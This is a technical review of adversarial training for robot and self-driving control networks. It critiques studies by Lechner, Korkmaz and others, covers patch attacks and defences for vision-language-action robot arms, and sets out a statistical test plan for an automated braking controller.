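The level 3 network probably failed every scenario because it had learned never to drive forward, which satisfies the safety rule. The training examples are spread evenly over the seven commands, four of which don't involve driving forward. A network that handled those four perfectly and never drove forward would score 57.1 percent, and the level 3 network's training accuracy was 57.3 percent.

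A few lines of software could give the ordinary network the same guarantee. The rule refers only to distance readings, so the software could check the scan and block the forward commands whenever a reading in the middle is too short. The network would behave as before on all other inputs, so the results don't show that safe driving and good driving conflict on this robot. Designers have to define a safety domain as a set of inputs before training on it, so a check like this should usually be possible, but the comparison on the robot did not include one.

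The guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't cover an object 21 centimetres away, and at levels 1 and 2 it doesn't hold if any reading is above 3 metres, unless the software shortens long readings first.

### Three kinds of error and a theorem

Lechner and colleagues also wanted to explain which errors robust training causes. They define three kinds, using a threshold η above which a loss counts as an error:

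- **A transient error** is a single input with a loss above η, while every other input within a small distance has a loss below η. A robot might give one wrong command in a run of correct ones.
- **A systematic error** is a loss above η on every input, as when a car always steers slightly too far left.
- **A conditional error** is a set of inputs on which the average loss is above η, while the average everywhere else is below η. A robot might drive well except in narrow hallways.

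They classify the vision network's errors as transient because the errors were spread over all seven scenarios. This is only indirect evidence, since a misreading could last for many frames in each scenario. They classify the follow network's errors as conditional, partly because the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, close to the edge of the safety domains. They also point out that the stricter networks failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed. But a network that had become worse overall would also fail the hardest scenarios first.

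Their theorem says that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. Let D be all the safety domains together, and suppose training has reduced the worst loss in every domain to at most δ. The claim is that

$$\mathbb E\big[L\mid x\in D\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[L\mid x\notin D\big].$$

The proof has two steps:

1. Inside the domains, the loss is at most δ, because training continued until it was.
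2. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least the average loss on the training examples, which is at least δ.

Most of the conclusion follows from the second step, which is close to an assumption. Lechner and colleagues assume that the total training loss is at least δ, to rule out tasks that are trivially easy to learn. Once the error is at most δ inside and at least δ outside, the proof is complete.

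The assumption also doesn't support the step, because it concerns the total of the two terms in the training formula, while the proof applies it to the ordinary loss alone. For example, if δ = 0.1, λ = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.02 and the safety term is 0.09, then the total is 0.11 and the assumption holds. The network could still have an average loss of 0.08 inside the domains and 0.03 outside, which is the opposite of what the theorem says.

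Even a repaired theorem could not show that the training had made anything worse, because it would compare two regions for the same network rather than a safety-trained network with an ordinary one. The printed algorithm also has a smaller error, which makes it stop after the minimum number of passes through the data even if the worst loss is still above δ. An "and" in the stopping rule should presumably be an "or".

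The paper then argues that the new errors tend to occur near the borders of the safety domains. The printed formula contradicts this, because it places the errors at least K away from every point in the domains. The proof has the same reversal. It assumes that inputs more than K apart don't affect each other's loss, but applies this assumption to inputs less than K apart.

Reversing the inequalities gives the intended argument. If an input is far from every domain, training on the domains can't have changed its loss, so any new error must be within K of a domain. That version is consistent, but it again relies on the assumption that training doesn't affect distant inputs. All inputs share the network's weights, so training on one region can change the output in a distant one. The paper also gives no value for K, so it's unclear which inputs count as near.

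A last proposition is meant to extend the result to adversarial training. The argument is that adversarial training can cause transient and systematic errors because both are special cases of conditional errors. But a method can cause some conditional errors without causing either of these. The case against adversarial training therefore depends on the experiments, though the three definitions are useful for describing what a robot does wrong.

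### Simulated driving in four seasons

Lechner and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 because research on image classifiers had suggested several ways to make networks robust with less loss of accuracy. They tried larger networks, a smoother activation function (SiLU), stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The study covers more than 400 networks on three tasks.

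In the driving task, a network learns from recordings of a human driver to predict how sharply the road ahead curves. It then steers a car in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded driving data. The training recordings came from summer and winter. The test recordings included new drives from those seasons, as well as autumn and night drives, which were absent from the training data. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the car left the road, for training budgets of 0, 1, 4 and 8 brightness levels.

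| Season | Small convolutional network | Large convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0 / 0 / 2 / 12 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Winter | 0 / 0 / 12 / 51 | 0 / 0 / 2 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Autumn | 1 / 30 / 61 / 85 | 1 / 14 / 67 / 86 | 0 / 43 / 74 / 78 |
| Night | 36 / 78 / 93 / 87 | 52 / 90 / 87 / 94 | 68 / 69 / 81 / 64 |

In familiar seasons, small budgets did little harm, and large budgets harmed the larger network and the transformer less than the other models. The smoother activation function led to much worse driving, with 77 crashes in summer and 82 in winter at a budget of 8.

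The autumn results are the most damaging in either study. Training against invisible changes of a single brightness level raised crashes from 1 in 100 to 30 in 100 for the small network, and from none to 43 in 100 for the transformer. At night every network drove badly, and the transformer crashed slightly less often when trained against changes of up to 8 levels than after ordinary training.

Nobody attacked the cameras in these runs, so the table shows how much adversarial training hurt performance without an attack, but not how many crashes the ordinary networks would have had under one. Some figures are also erratic. The transformer's autumn crashes went from 91 to 69 to 84 as the budget rose from 5 to 7, so differences of 10 or 20 crashes between neighbouring budgets may mean little. This variation is far too small to explain the rise in autumn crashes from almost none.

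### The best case for adversarial training

The gesture experiment did include attacks. Lechner and colleagues trained each network five times, tuning all its layers, and collected a test set of 459 new pictures at a different time and place. The original validation pictures were too easy because they came from the same sessions as the training pictures.

The table compares a convolutional network (ResNet50) with the smallest and largest vision transformers in the study, ViT-Small and ViT-Large. The first figure is accuracy on validation pictures attacked with a budget of 4, and the second is accuracy on the new pictures without an attack.

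| Training budget | ResNet50 | ViT-Small | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% / 93.5% | 15.6% / 94.1% | 44.1% / 85.9% |
| 1 | 72.4% / 86.1% | 70.3% / 84.6% | 77.6% / 89.9% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 76.0% | 89.2% / 83.3% | 92.3% / 89.6% |
| 4 | 90.7% / 68.6% | 94.4% / 75.2% | 93.3% / 71.0% |

ResNet50 shows the expected trade-off. At a budget of 2 it resists most attacks, but its error rate on new pictures rises from 6.5 to 24 percent. Testing only on the validation pictures would not have revealed this, because accuracy there without attacks fell by less than one point.

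ViT-Large was an exception, because training it with a budget of 1 or 2 made it much more robust and raised its accuracy on new pictures by about 4 points.

The best ordinary network, ViT-Small, had an error rate of 5.9 percent on unattacked test pictures. ViT-Large trained with a budget of 2 had an error rate of 10.4 percent, about 1.8 times as high, but it usually withstands attacks. An attack with a budget of 4 fools the ordinary ViT-Small about five times in six. Using ViT-Large in the robot therefore seems reasonable if attacks are at all likely, but not otherwise.

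Lechner and colleagues conclude that the side effects of adversarial training outweigh the recent improvements by an order of magnitude. This fits the autumn driving results fairly well but is too strong for the gesture results, where the largest network improved on both measures. However, the robust accuracy was measured on the easier validation images with a fairly simple multi-step attack, so it would be lower under a strong attack in a new place.

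Some of the worst gesture results look like failed training rather than a trade-off. Two larger convolutional networks, trained with a budget of 8, scored about 44 percent on the validation pictures with or without an attack. The "idle" pictures make up 45 percent of the dataset, so these networks probably classified every picture as "idle".

The third experiment returned to the follow network and widened it from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters. This raised validation accuracy at safety level 1 from 75.1 to 78.7 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for the ordinary network of the same width. At level 2 the widest network reached 78.5 percent, almost the same as at level 1. At level 3 no network got above 54 percent, which again suggests that the networks never drive forward.

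No safety-trained network reached 80 percent, which Lechner and colleagues treat as the minimum for acceptable driving. They based that minimum on the 2021 trial, where a network with 84.7 percent passed every scenario and one with 76.8 percent failed two. Any threshold between those figures would fit the trial equally well, so a network with 78.7 percent might have been good enough. Nobody tested these wider networks on the robot.

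### Later trials on robot arms

The finding that adversarial training can make a camera-based controller trained on a small dataset perform much worse still stands, but the broader claim that it makes robots worse no longer holds. No independent group seems to have repeated either study.

Most of the newer evidence concerns vision-language-action models. These are large networks, pre-trained on images and text, that take camera pictures and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, adapted one of them, π0, with a form of worst-case training:

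1. Use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the small change to a demonstrated movement that raises the training loss most.
2. Train on both the original and the changed movement, with a loss modelled on TRADES.
3. Pick a disturbance of the input, such as dead pixels or a rotated image, favouring the kinds that raise the loss most but still trying the others.
4. Add a gradient attack of up to 8/255 to the disturbed image, and train the network to make the original movement anyway.

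On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, adversarial training barely changed the success rate without disturbances, which went from 96.0 to 95.5 percent. It raised the average success rate under 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6 to 76.6 percent. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances gave only 61.8 percent, so it mattered that adversarial training chose harmful ones.

The gains were largest for disturbances like those used in training. The success rate with dead pixels rose from 20.8 to 93.8 percent. The success rate rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent under an external force on the arm, which training did not include.

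Guo and colleagues also tested a physical arm, the Fairino FR5, on four tasks with 25 demonstrations each. Without disturbances, every method succeeded in every trial. In one task, picking up a blue bowl, the robustly trained model succeeded in 92.5 percent of disturbed trials and the ordinary one in 37.5 percent. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 95.0 and 65.0 percent.

This is the clearest evidence against the 2021 conclusion, because it comes from a physical robot and a small dataset. But it isn't a direct test, because the disturbances were mostly ordinary ones, such as changed lighting and poor motor calibration. Every model also scored perfectly on undisturbed tasks, which could hide a modest loss in performance. Such a loss may be worth accepting if the model handles disturbances better. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 94 percent on undisturbed tasks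 to 58 percent on disturbed ones, while another's fell from 95 to 50 percent.

Adversarial training has also helped when the adversary changes the robot's situation or attacks only at selected moments. In *HyperSim* (2026), π0 trained on adversarial trajectories succeeded 60 percent of the time when a person abruptly moved the object during the task, compared with 25 percent when trained without those trajectories. *Keep on Going* attacks a humanoid's controller only in the states where it is vulnerable, and reports that this made whole-body movement more accurate. The autumn driving runs went wrong because the camera network was trained to ignore tiny changes in every picture, which neither of these methods does.

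### Trials with printed patches

Attacks on these models usually use an adversarial patch, a small area of the picture that the attacker can fill with any pattern. An attacker can print a patch and leave it in view of the camera, but would need access to the video feed to change every pixel slightly.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defended OpenVLA, another open model, against patches that cover about 5 percent of the picture. They retrained only the visual encoder $\mathcal E$, the part that turns a picture v into numbers for the rest of the model:

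$$\min_{\mathcal E}\;\mathbb E_v\Big[\tfrac12\big\|\mathcal E(v)-\mathcal E_0(v)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac12\big\|\mathcal E(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal E_0(v)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal E_0$ is the original encoder and v⊕δ is the picture with a patch on it. The first term keeps the output for a clean picture close to the original encoder's output, and the second pulls the output for the patched picture toward that same clean-picture output. The patch keeps changing during training and restarts from random colours every 1,000 steps.

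The table gives average failure rates over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. UADA and UPA are older patch attacks designed for OpenVLA, and EDPA is the attack used in the training.

| Patch | Original | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% |

Adversarial training raised the robot's failure rate without a patch by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied by task. Failures rose from 12.0 to 17.3 percent on one group of tasks and fell from 26.9 to 22.8 percent on another. Random patches became almost harmless, but the robot still failed most of the time under a deliberate attack.

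In 2021, Lechner and colleagues froze the part of the network that processes the picture. Xu and colleagues instead retrained that part and froze the part that makes decisions. This choice, along with the term that ties the new encoder to the old one, may explain why they lost so little clean performance. However, they ran all their experiments in simulation and did not test anything like a new season.

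*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested the same defence on a physical PiPER arm controlled by π0, with 100 trials for each of four tasks under each condition. Printed patches cut average success from 68.0 to 20.3 percent, and adversarial training raised it to 48.5 percent, recovering a little over half of the loss. Transferring what the model had learned from defending two other tasks worked almost as well, at 45.8 percent, without any adversarial training on the task itself. The paper reports success without patches only for the original policies, so it shows that adversarial training helps a physical robot under attack, but not how it affects performance without an attack, which Lechner and colleagues had measured.

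Some defences avoid this loss of performance by working without retraining the network. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that simple image processing, such as blurring, gives limited protection against patches. It instead proposes changing the model's internal values while the robot runs.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses the robot's joint sensors to defend against adversarial patches. Wang and colleagues found that successful patches distort the model's representation of the robot's own arm, sometimes by creating features that resemble a second arm. Their method uses the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture, then compares this with where the model's visual features place it. If the two positions disagree, the method blocks the suspicious parts of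 the picture until the positions match or it reaches a preset limit. It needs no retraining, and Wang and colleagues report that it also worked on a physical arm. It depends on accurate camera calibration and on joint sensors that the attacker can't falsify.

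## Robust policies that fail under ordinary changes

Adversarially trained driving networks left the road in simulated autumn runs in which only the season had changed and nobody was attacking the cameras. One possible explanation is that making a network resistant to small worst-case changes also makes it more fragile to larger, ordinary ones. Ezgi Korkmaz, a reinforcement learning researcher, has argued in several papers that this happens to policies that play Atari games. The experiments on image classifiers are better controlled and support a narrower version of the claim.

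### Corruptions that adversarial training helps and harms

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. The "low-pass" network filters fine detail out of every image before classifying it. AutoAugment trains on a varied mix of image transformations that its designers chose to improve clean accuracy.

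| Pictures | Ordinary | Adversarial | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
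| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training helped most where the ordinary network was weak, and did harm under brightness and fog, where the ordinary network was strong. Whether it looks like an improvement overall depends on the average used. Mean accuracy rose by almost 4 points, but mean corruption error, another common measure, was 8 percent worse than with ordinary training. Mean corruption error divides the error under each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so the rise in error from 5.1 to 13.0 percent under changed brightness counts as a factor of 2.6. Outdoor cameras encounter changes in brightness every day and glass blur rarely, so neither average is a good guide to how safe a car would be.

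The size of the harm also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Under changed contrast, the adversarially trained network was 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one in Ford and colleagues' study but only 5 points less accurate in Yin and colleagues', because Ford and colleagues' ordinary network performed better.

### Reliance on low frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry shading and large shapes, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Random noise alters all frequencies equally, so high frequencies make up a much larger share of the noise than of a natural picture.

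Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies. The network then loses little accuracy when noise corrupts the fine detail, but has less other information to use when fog corrupts the low frequencies. This is plausible because natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels can hide a faint texture but hardly changes a large shape, so a network trained against such attacks does better to ignore the texture.

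Researchers tested the idea by adding waves of equal ℓ2 size, one at a time, to 1,000 test pictures and measuring the error for each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The adversarially trained network was much more robust than the ordinary one at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. In a second test, with random noise in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

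The low-pass network in the table is further evidence. It had no adversarial training, yet removing fine detail alone made it better on glass blur and pixelation and worse on fog and contrast. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites independent work by Tsuzuku and Sato that found similar differences in sensitivity.

The fragility in these tests concerns changes larger than any the networks were trained to resist. The waves had an ℓ2 size of 4, more than twice that of the largest change the usual budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training does protect against a slight overall brightening, since that change falls within the budget.

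Frequency doesn't fully explain which changes a network can handle. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1 to 90.9 percent at the lightest level and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent at the heaviest. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but can't ignore low ones because they carry too much of the picture.

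### What the Atari studies measured

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for the same shift in policies that play RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The study compared ordinary policies with ones trained by SA-DDQN, a version of the SA-DQN defence. For each policy, an attack searched for the smallest change to a frame that switched the preferred action. Every pixel changed by less than 1/255, the limit the defence was trained for. The changes that fooled the defended policies were more concentrated at low frequencies than those that fooled the ordinary ones.

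Korkmaz infers that defended policies "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency changes, but the measurement can't establish this because it only shows the frequency of the smallest successful attack. Suppose an ordinary policy switches its action after a high-frequency change of size 1 or a low-frequency change of size 2, and a defended policy switches after a high-frequency change of size 6 or a low-frequency change of size 4. The smallest successful attack is high-frequency for the ordinary policy and low-frequency for the defended one, even though the defended policy is twice as resistant to low-frequency changes. The study also doesn't test natural changes.

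It also set each pixel of a frame to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much value the policy lost by changing its action in response. In Pong, the ordinary policy's losses were as widely spread as if about 2,480 of the frame's 7,056 pixels mattered equally. For the defended policy, the equivalent was about 4. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some weaknesses and creates others elsewhere. Having fewer sensitive pixels could also be an improvement, depending on how much each one matters.

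Natural changes came two years later, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. Korkmaz applied the same alteration to every frame of a game and measured the loss as a share of the gap between the policy's normal score and the lowest possible score. The comparison of defences used two games, with the following settings:

- **BankHeist:** contrast multiplied by 1.2 and 40 brightness levels added, a rotation of 1.4 degrees, a shift of one pixel in each direction, and a blur over 5 by 5 pixels.
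- **Pong:** contrast multiplied by 1.7 and 40 levels added, a rotation of 3 degrees, a shift of two pixels one way and one the other, and a blur over 3 by 3 pixels.

The other two changes were a slightly altered perspective and image compression artefacts. Each entry shows the percentage of the score that the ordinary, SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies each lost.

| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
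| Brightness and contrast | 97.1 / 88.1 / 95.9 | 99.6 / 100 / 100 |
| Compression | 98.4 / 96.0 / 100 | 96.2 / 100 / 100 |
| Perspective | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.6 / 99.2 / 100 |
| Blur | 98.3 / 0.3 / 98.5 | 100 / 80.5 / 90.1 |
| Rotation | 100 / 100 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 100 / 100 |
| Shift | 98.9 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Performance collapsed for almost every policy, so the table does not really support the claim that ordinary policies are more robust. The only large differences favour the defended policies, and the largest is under blur in BankHeist, where the SA-DDQN policy lost almost no performance.

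The comparison was matched in that every policy faced identical alterations. But the settings came from an earlier experiment, where those same settings had already ruined the ordinary policies' performance. At that strength, an ordinary policy could not outperform a defended one.

The frequency explanation only partly fits these results. It correctly predicts that defended policies perform better than ordinary ones under blur, which removes fine detail. But compression also removes fine detail, and defended policies did about as badly under it as ordinary ones.

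Korkmaz's main evidence is a graph of results at different strengths of alteration. Adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels made an adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. The graph is fairer than the table because it includes mild changes, but its caption names neither the game nor the defence.

Results from Oikarinen and colleagues offer a rough check on whether robust policies collapse under slight brightening. An attack budget of 5/255 allows a whole frame to be brightened by 5 levels. SA-DQN lost nearly every point in Pong under PGD attacks of that size, so it would not be surprising if slight brightening also made it collapse. RADIAL kept all or most of its score in Pong and BankHeist. If RADIAL collapsed when the screen became 5 levels brighter, PGD had missed one of the simplest attacks possible. That could happen, but showing it would require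 testing a named policy on a named game.

Korkmaz also calls the alterations imperceptible, based on a similarity score computed by a neural network. The setting used for Pong changes a pixel's brightness from 100 to 210, which anyone would notice. Whether people can see the alterations hardly matters for safety, since a car has to cope with glare even if its passenger can't see it.

The title of a 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, is the broadest statement of the claim. Korkmaz says the paper restates findings from earlier papers, including the brightness graph, so it doesn't count as a replication.

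*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) describes an attack on a policy defended with SA-DDQN. The attacker uses an ordinary policy to compute a harmful change for one random frame, then adds the same change to every frame the defended policy sees. The attack lowered the defended policy's score by 40 percent in RoadRunner, 76 percent in BankHeist and 100 percent in Pong. Random noise of the same size lowered it by 2 to 6 percent.

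An attacker can therefore harm a defended policy without access to it. But Korkmaz set the size of the change by checking that random noise of that size did little harm, rather than using the budget the defence had trained for. The workshop paper's table also has no results for ordinary policies under the same attack, so it can't show that the defence made policies more vulnerable.

### Wrong values for the other actions

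*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) proposes that defences such as SA-DQN do a different kind of damage. Their training penalty is meant to keep the preferred action ranked above the others, but it does not keep those other actions in the right order.

One of the paper's proofs gives an example of how the order of actions can change. Three actions have true values of 1, 0.10 and 0.09. The attacker does best by promoting the second action, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering that action's estimated value and raising the other two. With a 10 percent adjustment, the estimates become 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099. The policy still picks the right action, but it overestimates that action's value and ranks the second-best action last.

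Korkmaz tested trained policies for this by forcing each one to take its second-ranked action in a random share of states and, in a separate test, its lowest-ranked action. The table gives the percentage of the score lost, averaged over all shares from 0% to 100% of states.

| Game | Second-ranked action: ordinary / defended | Lowest-ranked action: ordinary / defended |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 19.1 / 44.9 | 39.8 / 31.1 |
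| RoadRunner | 24.7 / 41.4 | 39.3 / 34.5 |
| Freeway | 30.2 / 35.1 | 31.1 / 24.1 |

In all three games, the defended policy lost less by taking the action it ranked last than by taking the one it ranked second. The ordinary policies correctly lost more by taking the action they ranked last, though in Freeway the difference was within the margin of error.

A policy that always takes its preferred action never uses these rankings, so the damage may stay hidden in normal operation. It would matter if a safety filter blocked the preferred action and used the next one instead, or if an ordinary change in the image made the policy choose another action. Korkmaz did not test either case. The paper also claims that robust training destroys a policy's ability to reason, but three games and a constructed example are far too little evidence for that.

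### When the harm falls on the hardest class

All the classifier figures above are averages over ten classes, so they can hide a large loss in one class. An invented example shows why adversarial training can do the most harm to a class that was already hard. A detector separates cars from pedestrians by a single number. Cars average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and pedestrians average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both are equally common, and the detector needs a threshold between them.

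| Training | Threshold | Cars misclassified | Pedestrians misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.27 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Robust, budget 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

The ordinary threshold lies close to the cars because they are tightly clustered and few reach it. An attacker who can shift the number by 0.5 would push many cars across. Robust training therefore moves the threshold away from the cars and towards the pedestrians. Without an attack, the average error rises only from 1.2 to 2.0 percent, but the detector misses more than twice as many pedestrians.

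A real detector uses far more than one number, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. Testing whether it occurs requires measuring the error rate for each class in each kind of weather, before and after adversarial training.

### Broader training and the distance from Atari to the road

Defenders of robust training can point out that these Atari experiments measure game scores, not harm. The policy that loses every point in Pong after a 3-degree rotation was never trained on rotated screens, because the game always draws the screen at the same angle, whereas a car's training data normally includes some variation in light and camera position. The autumn driving runs are closer to physical danger, and performance still dropped in them even though the networks had trained on two seasons. Lechner and colleagues didn't test whether frequency caused the drop.

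Another reply is that training covers too narrow a set of changes. Two results support this. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and on unaltered pictures, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the training changes from overlapping with the test corruptions. Guo and colleagues also succeeded with robot arms that they trained on both gradient attacks and ordinary disturbances.

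But training on varied corruptions doesn't always protect against a new one. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on every corruption except fog and then tested them in fog, accuracy was 90.6 percent, barely above the ordinary network's 90.0. AutoAugment doesn't search for harmful changes, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a gradient attack. A system that faces both attackers and weather would need both adversarial training and data augmentation, and the combination would have to be tested.

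A third option is to repair the picture before it reaches the policy. Some recent defences use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct the likely true frame from the altered one and the frames before it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that Korkmaz's alterations either can be removed this way or are obvious to a person.

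They then show how to defeat such a repair. Their attack, SHIFT, uses its own diffusion model to produce a false frame that looks realistic, fits the preceding frames and leads the policy to take a low-value action. They report that it cut rewards by more than half in several environments and broke every defence they tried. In a driving simulator, an ordinary gradient attack of 15/255 covered the picture with visible noise but left the pedestrians in place. SHIFT removed the pedestrians from the crossing and left what looked like a normal picture of an empty road, so the repair had nothing to correct.

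## Testing a defence before a safety-critical system relies on it

An attack like SHIFT, which removed pedestrians from the picture, would be especially dangerous in an automated braking controller, which has to detect a person in time to stop. Suppose a manufacturer must choose which of two versions of such a controller to install, one adversarially trained and one not. Each version receives a camera image and a speed reading ten times per second and sets how hard to brake.

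At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds stops in 14.8 metres, just short of a pedestrian 15 metres away. If an attack hides the pedestrian for four more frames, or 0.4 seconds, the car hits them at 33 km/h. The test should therefore record impact speeds as well as collisions. It should also separate out encounters where the pedestrian appears less than 14.8 metres ahead, because no controller could avoid those collisions by braking.

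### A test plan for a braking controller

Both versions drive through the same simulated encounters in closed loop, under four conditions:

1. **No attack.** The sensors are accurate and the weather is like that in the training data.
2. **Sensor noise.** Random errors match those measured on the real camera and speed sensor.
3. **Collision-seeking attack.** An adversary falsifies the observations and earns reward only for collisions.
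4. **New weather.** Fog, snow and low sun are absent from the training data of both versions.

For the third condition, the testers freeze each controller and train a new adversary against it, together with any filter or backup that will run in the car. They repeat this with the adversary's budget below, at and above the one used in training, because some defences did worse than no defence outside their training budget. They should also train each version of the controller at least five times, since a single network may be unusually good or bad.

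A controller could avoid hitting anyone by braking constantly, so the testers also need to measure how well it drives. They can send both versions along empty roads and record unnecessary braking and the time lost per trip. Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and cars need separate counts, because an average could hide a much worse result for one group.

These invented results show how to read such a test. All but the last row give collisions per 3,000 encounters.

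| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 6 |
| Sensor noise | 9 | 7 |
| Collision-seeking attack | 1,900 | 300 |
| Fog, absent from training | 40 | 210 |
| Unnecessary braking per 1,000 km | 1 | 9 |

The defended controller looks almost four times safer on total collisions, but only because a quarter of the test encounters were attacked. Suppose that on real roads 90 percent of encounters happen in clear weather and 10 percent in fog. Per 3,000 encounters, the defended controller then causes about 21 more collisions without attacks and 1,600 fewer under attack. It is safer overall only if attackers target more than about 1 encounter in 80. Most of the extra collisions happen in fog, so the manufacturer should try to improve the controller's performance there before choosing between the two.

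The difference between 2 and 6 collisions without an attack is weak evidence that one controller is better, because two equally good controllers would split eight collisions at least that unevenly 29 percent of the time.

### How many runs without a failure

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent when p is 0.001:

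$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 runs without a failure therefore support the claim. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand, because adding runs after each failure until the total looks acceptable would invalidate the confidence level. Neither controller in the invented example would pass, even without an attack.

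The test can also reject a good controller. One that fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the situations the car will meet. Thirty scenarios repeated 100 times each are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different ones. Each condition also needs its own 3,000 runs, since good results in clear weather don't support a claim about fog. If engineers retrain the controller after a failure, they need to test it on new scenarios, because it may have learned only to pass the old ones.

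### Why known attacks cannot support a claim about unknown ones

Testers can approximate a random sample of ordinary traffic but not of future attacks, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. If a controller survives 3,000 runs under one attack, its failure rate under that attack is probably below 1 in 1,000, but a different attack could still succeed almost every time.

This happened to the ATLA policy for the Ant robot. It held up fairly well against older attacks, but PA-AD exposed a weakness that more runs of those attacks would not have revealed.

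The manufacturer can accurately claim that the controller withstood the attacks tested, at the budgets and with the amount of computation used in the tests. To claim that it withstands every attack within a budget, the manufacturer needs a proof, such as a reachability analysis.

The Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a German government guide, covers only existing defences and advises readers to keep reassessing them as new attacks appear. It also recommends separate tests for natural disturbances. It gives a camera as an example of a medium-risk input source, and a decision that the AI system carries out by itself as an example of high risk. A braking controller has both features, so its attack tests should be repeated whenever a relevant new attack is published.

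### Comparing attack results with safety standards

Safety standards usually limit failures per hour. The strictest level in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, looks for a faster check. Its first paper, written with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth in 2023, estimates that testing computer vision directly against safety standards would take between ten million and a trillion images for every software change. The researchers instead propose using attacks to estimate the worst case:

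1. Measure the failure rate on unaltered images and under several kinds of attack.
2. Repeat this with different settings for the network, the defence and the attack, to get a range of results.
3. Reject any network that does not consistently meet the standard.

The researchers tested defences on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The defences included adding noise, reducing the precision of the images and hiding the network's confidence. The eight attacks, each run on 100 images, included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), printed-style patches, changes to a few pixels and an attack that uses only the predicted label. No defence helped against all of them, and defences generally lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The worst failure rates were around 0.1 per second on MNIST and 100 per second on CIFAR-10, compared with the researchers' limit of 10⁻⁹ per second for life-threatening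 failures.

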